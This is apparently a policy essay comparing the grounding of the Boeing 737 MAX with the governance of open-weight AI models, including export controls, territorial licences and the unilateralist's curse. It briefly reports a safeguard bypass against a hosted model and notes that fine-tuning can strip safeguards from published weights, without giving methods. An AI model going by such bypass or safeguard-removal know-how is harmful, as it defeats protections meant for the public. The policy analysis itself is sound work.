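Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software, known as MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

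Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had received information about the software only in fragments and had not assessed it as a whole. The foreign authorities that validated the design did not catch the fault either. Brazil's regulator reportedly listed MCAS among the changes pilots needed training on, but still approved the aircraft.

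After the first MAX crash, the FAA issued a directive on how pilots should respond, and other authorities followed its lead. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Congress made the analysis public a year later. No authority grounded the MAX in the four months between the crashes, although each had the power to. The other authorities were relying on the state of design, the United States, to tell them how serious the problem was.

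After the second crash, foreign authorities grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China's authority acted first, on 11 March, grounding about a quarter of the 387 MAX aircraft then in service. On the same day the FAA told foreign authorities it was too early to draw conclusions. Singapore and Australia suspended flights on 12 March, and Britain, France and Germany closed their airspace to the MAX hours before EASA grounded it across the EU. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency saw no basis for a grounding and no foreign authority had given it data that would justify one. Canada grounded the aircraft the next morning, citing satellite data on the crashed plane's path, and the FAA followed that afternoon.

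| Authority | Grounded in March 2019 | Allowed the MAX to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | Conditions issued in December 2021; Chinese airlines resumed in January 2023 |
| Indonesia | 11 March | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March | September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March | February 2021 |
| Britain | 12 March | 27 January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March | 20 January 2021 |
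| United States | 13 March | 18 November 2020 |

These governments had relied on an American approval for about two years and stopped relying on it in two or three days. They did not need the FAA's consent or proof of what had caused the crash. EASA's order of 12 March 2019 also applied to foreign airlines. *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021), which replaced that order, binds organisations outside the Union that hold an EASA certificate.

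The FAA's approval did not end the groundings elsewhere. Its directive of November 2020 required new software that compares two sensors, wiring changes, revised manuals and a test flight for each aircraft. The FAA separately required simulator training for pilots. EASA had set four conditions of its own soon after the grounding: investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, EASA had to approve the design changes, its engineers had to complete a wider independent review, and crews had to receive enhanced training. About 20 of its experts worked on this for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). Its director, Patrick Ky, said that EASA had flown its own tests and "did not rely on others" (AirlineRatings, *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*). Canada's authority reported spending "well over 15,000 review hours" (PAX News, 2021).

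The extra conditions were small by comparison. Transport Canada (2020) required a cockpit procedure that lets the captain switch off the stick shaker, a loud warning that vibrates the control column and had distracted the crews in both accidents. EASA allowed the same and temporarily barred pilots from using the autopilot on certain high-precision approaches. Otherwise, its directive largely matched the American one.

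An authority that can keep an aircraft out of a large market has a say in how the manufacturer repairs it. Europe and Canada spent tens of thousands of hours on their reviews, which had more effect than their final differences with the FAA suggest, because they were pressing for changes while Boeing and the FAA were still working on the design. Transport Canada (2021) describes its own experts as "instrumental in guiding the aircraft design changes". EASA also obtained a commitment from Boeing to improve the aircraft further after it returned to service.

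Authorities can also use the power to ground aircraft for reasons other than safety. China kept the MAX out of service two years longer than Europe did, and safety may not explain the whole delay, because the pandemic had cut demand for air travel and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. Inside the EU, some member states had not yet lifted their own airspace bans when EASA cleared the aircraft, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Boeing had to satisfy each authority separately, and an airline could not fly the MAX on an international route until every authority along it had cleared the aircraft.

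### The five questions for aircraft

A country can almost completely stop airliners from entering, because an airliner needs a runway, fuel and permission from air traffic control, and controllers can see it coming. When Britain closed its airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, two Turkish Airlines MAX flights on their way there turned back.

Authorities can also identify an aircraft, since each one has a serial number and a registration painted on its side. Parts are harder to trace. In 2023 airlines discovered that AOG Technics, a London dealer, had sold engine parts with forged safety certificates, and the parts turned up in more than a hundred engines. The 737 MAX posed a different problem, because every authority could identify the aircraft but few understood what one piece of its software, MCAS, could do.

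Harm from an aircraft does not always stay in the countries that admitted it. People from some 35 countries died on Flight 302, among them 18 Canadians. Even if Canada had refused to validate the MAX in 2017, those passengers could still have boarded an Ethiopian aircraft in Addis Ababa. Kenya lost 32 people, more than any other country. The flight was bound for Nairobi, so Kenya could have kept that aircraft off the route by closing its airspace to the MAX after the Lion Air crash, but Article 33, as the American court read it in the DC-10 case, would have prohibited the closure.

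Passengers choose to fly, and their governments can warn them about airlines. Since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines that it bars from its airspace, which also tells Europeans which carriers to avoid elsewhere. People on the ground have no such choice. In October 1992 an Israeli Boeing 747 cargo plane, which the Dutch had neither designed nor registered, hit a block of flats after leaving Amsterdam, killing 39 residents and the four people aboard. Two of its engines had torn off because of a weakness in how the design attached them to the wing.

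Even so, the 747 had to be over the Netherlands to kill people there, and the Dutch government controlled that airspace. A country that bars an aircraft type from its airspace protects everyone on its territory from a crash of that type. Only its citizens who board one abroad remain exposed. Aircraft emissions are the exception, because carbon dioxide warms every country regardless of where the aircraft is registered, and a country can't prevent that warming by closing its airspace.

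Withdrawal works better for aircraft than for medicines. A grounded airliner sits on a known airfield, nobody can copy it, and its owner depends on the manufacturer for parts and instructions. Iranian airlines have still kept a small fleet of old American aircraft flying for decades under sanctions, partly with smuggled parts, but this has taken great effort.

Countries can also learn from each other's early experience with an aircraft. The American and European procedures require each authority to track and investigate defects in the aircraft it certified and tell the other side about any unsafe condition. The country where an aircraft is registered reports problems back to the authority that certified it. Slow production also helps, because manufacturers can fix defects before delivering most of the aircraft. The MAX entered service in May 2017, and when countries grounded it in March 2019,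 Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the roughly 5,000 that airlines had ordered. Boeing could deliver the rest with corrected software.

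## What a country can and cannot stop once weights are published

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Before the weights were published, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 from everyone by shutting down its servers, but afterwards it could withdraw only its own service.

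### From upload to everyday use

The time it takes to copy a model depends on the number of parameters, the number of bits used to store each one and the speed of the connection. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in about 67 minutes.

K3's published files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but Moonshot stores some of them more precisely. Downloading the files would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about a day and a half on a home connection a tenth as fast.

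Moonshot uploaded K3's files to Hugging Face, the American website where most developers publish open models. About seven hours earlier, 1,821 people had signed up for an email alert, according to the countdown page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026). Engineers at vLLM, an open-source project for running models on servers, had spent the previous week preparing for K3 and supported it from the first day. Willison found seven companies selling access to it that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's price.

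Once a model's weights are published, other developers tend to copy, modify and host them within weeks, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Within about a week, a small company called Unsloth had compressed the files from roughly 720 gigabytes to 131 by storing most parameters in fewer bits, which reduced quality somewhat, and had posted the result for anyone to download. By then, other developers had uploaded more than 500 modified versions. Microsoft was offering R1 to its cloud customers by 29 January. In February, the search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Chinese government's line.

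None of these companies needed to ask DeepSeek for permission, because its licence allowed all of this. Anyone who ignores a licence can do the same with a model with stricter terms.

### What it takes to run K3

Far fewer people can run K3 than can download it. For each token (a word or piece of a word), K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, but the next token may use different ones, so the operator has to keep the whole model in fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 processors or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits in a single B300 server, and an operator using Nvidia's slightly older B200 needs at least sixteen.

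Renting is much cheaper than buying. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 of its H100 processors, a type Nvidia introduced in 2022, for $64 an hour. That was the rate for spare capacity, which the company can take back at short notice. A month of continuous use would cost about $46,000, and a weekend about $3,000. Hyperstack was testing its own product, but the price does not depend on any unusual technique. Webster's estimate that the most capable open models need millions of dollars of hardware is therefore closer to the cost of a large service than to what a criminal group would pay for a few days.

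Most people will never rent a server to run K3, because companies that host it charge about $15 per million output tokens. A government has some control over those companies and over cloud providers, but much less over an organisation that owns its machines, and those machines need not be American. By 5 November Moonshot had also published the weights of the next version, K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Huawei announced that its chips could run it, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Both versions are large enough to fall under China's draft export controls, but the ministries had not yet adopted those controls.

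### The June switch-off

Six weeks before Moonshot published K3, the American government showed how completely it could withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on defensive security. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of this.

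At 5:21 in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order barred access to two of its models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight.

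The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5's users could then use only the altered version. The same steps took twenty months for the 737 MAX in the United States and nineteen days for Fable 5.

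It is less clear that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic considers the bypass minor and says every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Moonshot had published the weights of a coding version of K2.7 on 12 June, the day of the order, according to AI Tech Connect's *Kimi K2.7-Code*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its test result, but if the result is right, the government had switched off an ability that people could get from a downloaded file.

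The legal basis was also weak. Customers of a hosted model ordinarily receive answers, not weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether providing answers counts as releasing technology to a foreigner. Handing over the weights probably would count, but the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. American export law therefore fits weights best before publication, while they are still secret on the developer's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

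Suppose researchers had found a serious danger in K3 on 28 July. Moonshot could have closed its own service, deleted its page on Hugging Face and published a safer version. Its licence would have given it some control over large hosts, because companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. The American government could have ordered American companies to stop offering K3. But anyone who had already downloaded the files could have kept using them.

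The ability to switch off a hosted model also put customers in other countries at risk of losing access. A firm in Japan lost Fable 5 for nineteen days because of a decision by the American government, and no Japanese authority could have restored it. The country that controls a hosted model's provider can block the model everywhere, but once a country has allowed the weights to be published, people everywhere can get them and a later refusal can't withdraw them.

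Companies that publish weights were quick to advertise the difference. On 13 June, one day after the American order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a model that any enterprise could download and run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see this as a response to the order. Z.ai could have changed its marketing in a day, but it must have had most of the release ready because training a model takes longer. The paper's larger point, that the shutdown taught foreign customers to distrust American hosted models, is still plausible.

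### Licences that leave out a territory

Some developers use licences to try to keep published weights out of particular countries. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies individuals who live in the European Union, and companies with their main place of business there, the right to use the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The licence for Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 model goes further and does not apply at all in the European Union, Britain or South Korea (Tencent, 2025).

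Meta's restriction depends more on who the user is than on where the model runs. According to Meta's FAQ, a French resident who works for an American company may use the model at work but not at home. The company may also sell Europeans products containing the model. So a French hospital may not build its own system on the model but may buy one from an American supplier, though patients would be exposed to the model's mistakes in either case.

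This makes sense if the purpose is to protect Meta. In July 2024, the company announced that it would withhold its multimodal models from the European Union, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. It did not suggest that the models were dangerous to Europeans.

Hugging Face backed up the restriction on Llama 3.2, an earlier generation of these models, by refusing downloads from the EU. Durner reported this in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* when the models came out. Other accounts soon posted copies without the block. Only the developer can enforce the licence against people who use such copies, and it would first have to find them. It might then have to persuade a court that copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled.

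The restrictions do affect people who want to obey the law. In a forum post titled *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, an EU resident, asked whether he could lawfully publish videos made with Tencent's video model or should leave it alone. A company with lawyers would probably avoid it. A territorial licence could therefore keep a model out of most European businesses, but it does not stop someone who intends to use the model illegally.

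If country B asked country A to let a developer publish a model everywhere except in B, a licence like Tencent's would be about the most A could offer.

### Why an altered copy is no longer the tested item

A safety test measures how one set of parameters behaves. Anyone who has the weights can change those parameters, and so the behaviour, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model already has most of its abilities. Perplexity released its version of DeepSeek's R1 within a month of the original. A regulator who had tested how the original answered political questions would have learned almost nothing about how Perplexity's version answered them.

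People can also remove a model's safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove than those of hosted ones. Providers of hosted models can also add protections outside the model, such as the classifier Anthropic built in June, but a person who runs a downloaded model can leave these out.

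Developers may be able to make some safeguards harder to remove. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported training models of about seven billion parameters after filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. This protection withstood much more deliberate retraining than earlier ones had. But the models could still use such material if someone supplied it in the prompt, and it is uncertain how well filtering would work on a model four hundred times larger. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

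A company needs a new approval from the regulator to change a drug's formula, and so does an airline that wants to modify an airliner's structure. But anyone who has a model's published weights can alter them without asking for approval.

An authority could respond by testing what a model might do after someone alters it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that the result did not cross its own danger thresholds. This is a much better test for open weights than one that assumes the developer's safeguards are permanent. But it can only cover the ways to alter a model that the testers know about and have the resources to try, and the published weights will still be available when someone finds better ones.

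### The five questions for open weights

The table applies the five questions to all three products. The answers for open weights assume that the developer has already published the files.

| Question | Medicines | Aircraft | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the country stop entry? | Mostly, though travellers and parcels get through | Almost completely | No, though it can make downloads less convenient |
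| Can it identify the item? | Yes in the licensed trade, poorly outside it | Yes, though forged parts can escape notice | An exact copy easily, an altered one with difficulty |
| Does the harm stay where the item was admitted? | Mostly, with antibiotic resistance the main exception | Mostly, except for citizens who fly abroad and for emissions | It depends on the use, and cyberattacks do not |
| Can the item be withdrawn later? | Yes, country by country, until stocks run out | Yes, within days | From hosted services, but not from people who hold copies |
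| Can others learn from early use before they are exposed? | Yes, sometimes over years | Yes, while most aircraft are still undelivered | Only if the developer delays publication |

Blocking a download site does not keep published weights out of a country. China has more practice than any other country at controlling what its residents can reach online, and it has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese developers still get foreign models from mirror sites and from ModelScope, a similar service that Alibaba runs. Even if a country blocked the mirrors too, a traveller could bring in K3 on a two-terabyte portable drive. Unlike a packet of tablets, the files can be copied, so one drive can supply the whole country.

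*Identification.* A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether two files are identical. Customs officers or a cloud company could use one to recognise an unaltered copy of Moonshot's K3, but the hash no longer matches if someone changes a single parameter. Investigators can still look for signs of which model it was built from in its structure, configuration files or phrasing, as people did with Rakuten's model, but this takes expertise and usually a reason for suspicion. If the model runs on a private server and users see only its answers, an official may have nothing to examine.

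Where the harm from an open-weight model falls depends on how the same file is used. If a developer offers K3 to a clinic and it gives bad medical advice, the patients harmed will mostly be in the clinic's country. An attacker who uses K3 against a computer network can harm victims in any country that has one. Regulators don't usually think of the location of harm from a drug or an airliner as changing with each use.

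Published models go out of use as people move to better ones, which may be the closest thing open weights have to an expiry date. Ordinary users have no reason to keep an inferior model, but attackers may need only one that is good enough, and may prefer an old model with its safeguards already removed to a new one with them intact. Defenders can reduce the danger from an old model by fixing the software flaws it can find.

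Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model eleven days before publishing its weights, which let outsiders examine it while Moonshot could still decide to withhold them. An independent British test found K3's cyber abilities far behind those of the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its own services first. Such a delay is much shorter than the one that helped Frances Kelsey with thalidomide, and outsiders cannot use it to find out what a model will do after retraining. They also have no power to act on what they learn. If the British test had found something alarming, Britain could only have asked Moonshot or the Chinese government to withhold the weights.

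Hardware costs and the time needed to adapt a published model slow attackers down, so some countries will be harmed before others. Countries that haven't yet been harmed can use the warning to strengthen their defences, but they can't keep the model out.

### When the file crosses and when the harm crosses

A refusal can fail in two ways. In the first, the file gets into the country that refused it. Suppose B refuses a model, but a man in B downloads it and uses it to make fake sexual images of his neighbours. Because he and his victims are both in B, the police can arrest him and a court can order websites to take the images down. B could also have made the offence less likely by forbidding local companies to offer the model as a service, since most people who commit this kind of offence will not rent 32 processors to run it themselves.

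In the second case, the model harms people in B even though no copy enters the country. Suppose that B keeps out every copy, but a gang in a third country runs the model on rented machines and uses it to break into the computers of a hospital in B. The ban has not made the hospital any safer. The victims whom CrowdStrike linked to DeepSeek's model were in this position. A strict ban could even leave B worse off if it stopped the hospital's own staff from using the model to find weaknesses before the gang did.

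Hosted models can also cause harm across borders. As Reddie observes, their weights can stay in the United States while people all over the world use their capabilities. But if the gang uses a hosted model to attack the hospital, the provider may notice the attack and close the account. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly to detect misuse. B can also ask the provider to act and, if it refuses, ask the provider's home government. With a published model, no provider can cut the gang off, so B has to rely on its own defences and on the police in the gang's country.

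Controls inside B can do a good deal about harm that people in B do to each other, even after the weights have arrived. They can do almost nothing about an attack from abroad or an epidemic that starts with someone misusing a model there. To prevent those harms by controlling the model itself, B would have needed a say before the developer published the weights, when the decision was A's.

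## The case that reciprocal acceptance fails when one approval releases to everyone

Countries can trust foreign drug inspectors and aircraft engineers because they can limit the damage when those people get something wrong. They have no such protection once a file has spread, and the case against recognising release approvals for open weights rests on this difference. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

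1. Once one authority lets a developer publish a model's weights, people in every country can obtain them and no country can take them back.
2. Some authority will sometimes approve a model that other countries would have refused, because it tolerates more harm, makes a mistake or ignores harm abroad.
3. A developer needs only one approval to publish.
4. Every country therefore faces the consequences of the most lenient approval anywhere, whichever authorities it has chosen to trust.
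5. A country can prudently accept foreign approvals only if it can limit what a bad one costs it, by choosing its partners, refusing the product or withdrawing it later.
6. None of these stops the spread of published weights.
7. So no country should agree to treat foreign permission to publish weights as its own.

The argument leaves open whether countries should accept each other's test results, or approvals of hosted models that a provider can switch off.

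### The highest limit anywhere

Suppose each country tolerates expected harm from a product up to some limit, measured on a common scale. B's limit is 2, C's is 3, A's is 5 and D's is 9. If B reviews drugs alone, its patients face drugs with an expected harm of up to 2. If B recognises A's approvals, they face drugs with an expected harm of up to 5. D's limit does not affect them, because B has not agreed to recognise D's approvals. A country that controls its imports therefore faces products with expected harm up to the highest limit among itself and the partners it recognises.

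If the product is an open-weight model, B is exposed to models up to 9, which is D's limit, whether or not B recognises anyone. Let *L* be a country's limit. With a gate and A as its only partner, B's exposure is max(*L*_B, *L*_A). Without a gate, it is the highest *L* of any country. B could lower its own limit to zero, or A could lower its limit from 5 to 1, and B's exposure would still be 9 because D's limit is the highest.

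Economists have found the same pattern in a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which would be so cheap that one medium-sized country could do it for everybody. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) models a world in which each country has a preferred amount of cooling. If all are free to act, the world gets the largest amount that any country prefers, which is more than the others wanted. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which countries do too little because they hope others will pay. He acknowledges that the world might still be better off than with no cooling. Likewise, too many open releases could be better than none.

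Weitzman's result depends on two assumptions, that acting costs nothing and that other countries cannot undo the action. Published weights fit the second assumption better than the particles do, since those from a volcanic eruption stop cooling the planet after a year or two. Weights fit the first only after someone has paid to train the model. D's limit of 9 therefore matters only if a developer in D can produce or obtain a model that harmful. A country without an AI industry can be lenient without hurting anyone, at least until a foreign developer goes there for approval.

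### When authorities make mistakes

Authorities with identical limits can still reach different decisions because they make mistakes. Suppose each has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model. If *n* authorities judge it independently and the developer may apply to them all, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten authorities and a 5 percent chance of wrongful approval at each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

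For a drug, B's exposure would be much lower. B would admit a dangerous drug 5 percent of the time if it relied on its own review, and about 14 percent of the time if it also recognised two partners' approvals. It could withdraw the drug when it discovered the mistake.

Real authorities' errors would be correlated, because they would use similar tests, read the same developer documents and lack the same knowledge about what people might do with a model after retraining it. Stickler et al. (2023) model this correlation by having agents all make the same observation with probability *c* and separate observations otherwise. If each authority makes a single decision this way, the chance of at least one wrong approval is *cp* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]. The table uses a 5 percent error rate and compares independent authorities with authorities that see the same evidence half the time.

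| Authorities the developer may ask | Chance of a wrong approval, independent errors | Chance of a wrong approval, shared evidence half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% |

Independent review helps catch mistaken drug approvals, but it makes mistaken open-weight releases more likely. If country A wrongly approves a drug, independent reviewers in country B have a 95 percent chance of catching the mistake, while reviewers who share A's blind spot will miss it too. When any one approval is enough to publish a model, each additional independent reviewer gives the developer another chance of a mistaken approval. Countries could reduce the number of chances by pooling their tests, but they would all be wrong together if the shared test was bad.

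### The unilateralist's curse

The error calculation is an instance of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The curse arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them want only the common good, the one with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides for the rest. In one of the paper's examples, nineteen of twenty nations decide against cooling the planet and the twentieth goes ahead. Too many dangerous models can therefore be released even if no authority is lax or selfish.

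Bostrom and colleagues treat each agent's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent.

The curse is much weaker for actions that are obviously bad. If the true value is two standard deviations below zero, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one of ten independent agents wrongly approves. At three standard deviations, the chance is little more than 1 percent. This suggests that ten competent authorities would nearly always refuse an obviously dangerous model, and the curse mostly affects close cases. The exception is a danger that authorities cannot estimate well. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*,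 points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theory and "different actors will get very different views". The danger from a model that might help someone start an epidemic is probably hard to estimate for this reason.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often already manage the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a screening test suggests side effects, because many later stages of development exist to find them. An optimistic drug regulator is in a similar position, because other countries will review the drug before their patients take it. No comparable check follows once an authority allows a developer to publish weights. Armstrong lists future AI among the cases where the curse matters most, because it is new, poorly regulated and capable of rare but extreme harm.

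National approval does not remove the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule of deferring to existing laws and conclude that where no international law applies, "the nation that evaluates the initiative most positively is most likely to allow it". The same problem then arises among governments instead of individual developers. There are fewer governments than developers, so national approval should still reduce the number of mistakes.

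A careful authority could correct for the curse without a treaty. Before approving a model, officials could ask what they should believe if every other authority would refuse it. In one example by Bostrom and colleagues, two agents should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. A commenter on the forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* observed that an agent who adjusts this way is already following the philosophers' remedy. Officials would need to know roughly how many other authorities could approve the model, and it would help to know which had already refused it.

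*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants imposed risky events on others too often because they paid too little attention to what others might know. Reluctance to take sole blame for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Release authorities would be few and would know the stakes, so the unilateralist's curse may affect them less than the formula implies. An agreement could weaken that reluctance if officials came to feel that their partners shared the blame.

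Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support their principle, since people who ignored general disapproval seem to have done a lot of good. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its objection on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies were so hostile to independent action that encouraging it could have helped. Neither reply settles whether today's authorities would be too cautious or too permissive about open weights.

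### Shopping for the easiest authority

The 40 percent figure assumes that a developer may apply to all ten authorities. If the developer had to get permission from its own government and could not move to another country, only one authority would matter, and the chance of a wrong approval would be 5 percent.

A developer that could choose its authority would learn which was easiest, so it would not need to try them at random. Europe has seen this with medical devices. Under the rules in force in 2012, a manufacturer could pick any of dozens of assessment bodies and sell its device throughout the European Union on that body's certificate. Reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal hip implant with the faults of one that its maker had recalled, and found a Slovak body willing to certify it. The European Union has since tightened the rules for these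 bodies.

Even if developers stay where they are, several of them may produce similar models under different governments. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 finding from British government tests that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. So an authority that refuses one developer may delay a dangerous ability by less than a year before another authority faces the same decision about a rival's model.

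### Harm and benefit abroad

An authority that measures harm perfectly may still approve too many releases, because most of the harm falls on other countries. Suppose publishing a model would bring country A $1 billion and cause $20 billion of expected harm worldwide, 3 percent of it in A. A would approve the release because its gain exceeds its own expected loss of $0.6 billion, and the rest of the world would bear the other $19.4 billion. Commey describes a developer's decision similarly, with the developer weighing its profit against only the share of the harm it has to bear.

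A would refuse if it bore more than 5 percent of the 20 billion in harm, because its share would then exceed its gain of 1 billion. If harm fell on countries in proportion to the size of their economies, a country like France, with about 3 percent of world output, would approve. The United States and China would bear several times as much harm and would refuse, unless their gains were also larger. This makes the incentive problem less severe than the example suggests, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models.

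But their gains may well be larger, because a government can value influence as well as money. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists what the United States gains when other countries build on its open models, including closer ties with allies, more say over international norms and less foreign demand for rival models. A government that counts these gains will accept a higher share of the harm.

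Countries can refuse to import an aircraft, which shifts some of the harm from a bad approval back to the country that granted it. When other authorities grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing could not deliver aircraft to their airlines, so a bad American approval cost an American company money. A developer that gives its weights away has no deliveries for other countries to block, although it may lose paying customers if those countries forbid companies to host the model.

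Authorities also ignore benefits abroad, which can lead them to refuse too many releases. Suppose a model would do 30 billion dollars of good worldwide and 20 billion of harm. A would receive 1 billion of the benefit and bear 6 percent of the harm, or 1.2 billion, so it refuses, and the world loses a net gain of 10 billion. Commey adds that a company that earns its money from controlled access may prefer more restriction than is good for society, and a government that wants to protect such a company could share that preference.

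If A wrongly refuses a good model, another country may allow a similar one, but if A wrongly approves a dangerous one, no other country can reverse the decision. This is a reason to worry more about excessive approval, though a weaker one if developers cannot easily go elsewhere. It would disappear if any country could veto publication. Ten authorities that each independently refused a good model 5 percent of the time would then block it about 40 percent of the time.

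Economic theory gives some support to the worry about recognition itself. *A comparative institutional analysis of agreements on product standards* (Costinot 2008) compares mutual recognition with national treatment, under which a country applies its own rules equally to imports and domestic goods. It finds that the level of harm to third parties at which governments impose standards is too high under mutual recognition and too low under national treatment. Costinot therefore prefers national treatment where countries trade heavily in goods that do a lot of such harm. But B cannot apply national treatment to open weights at the border, because the file gets in whatever B's rules require.

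### Whether recognition would be idle

The most serious objection is that this is an argument against publishing weights and has nothing to do with recognition. B faces models up to D's limit of 9, and the same 40 percent chance of a wrong approval, with or without an agreement. If B refused to recognise A's approval, the weights would still reach B on the same day. An agreement to recognise release approvals would then have no effect, and so would add no danger.

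Commey goes further, suggesting that even A's refusal may achieve little against the most capable attackers. In Commey's illustrative baseline, these attackers need on average about a year to obtain a substitute by stealing, copying or waiting for a rival's release, while ordinary defenders need about 17 months. Under those assumptions, about 61 percent of the capable attackers would have a substitute within a year without A's help. These rates are not measurements, and Commey stresses that casual attackers, who have few other routes, would gain almost the full benefit of a release. A's decision therefore still affects how much risk a release adds, but the objection that B's recognition of that decision has no effect remains.

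The objection is right about the file's arrival, but it fails if recognition changes what developers and governments do, which could happen in three ways.

Recognition makes a lenient authority more attractive to developers. Without an agreement, a developer that wants to sell services in B has to satisfy B's regulator, and may change the model or hold back the weights to do so, much as Boeing accepted European and Canadian demands to get the 737 MAX flying again. With an agreement, the developer can get A's approval and sell in B without meeting B's demands. D's limit of 9 is the most harm that B could face. B may face less if developers want the approval of stricter countries, but recognition removes that reason for restraint. The fake hip implant shows that the danger is real where one certificate gives access to every market, but nobody knows how much developers of open models care about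 any one country's approval.

If B must accept A's decision under a recognition agreement, its government will also find it hard to justify paying for a laboratory to examine the same model. A review in B before publication might have found a danger that A missed and given B's diplomats evidence to show A. After publication, B could not recall the weights, but its reviewers could still tell hospitals and banks which weaknesses to repair. B could keep its laboratory under the agreement, but finance ministries tend to cut work that has no legal effect.

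The third effect is the most certain, because the agreement would require it. If A's approval counts as B's own, companies in B may host the model and public bodies may buy it. Few people can run the largest models themselves, so this could greatly increase the number of people in B who use a dangerous one. B could keep its own rules about hosting, but the agreement would then have almost no content. Developers do not need B's consent to publish a model, so the power B would give up by recognising A's approval is its control over use at home.

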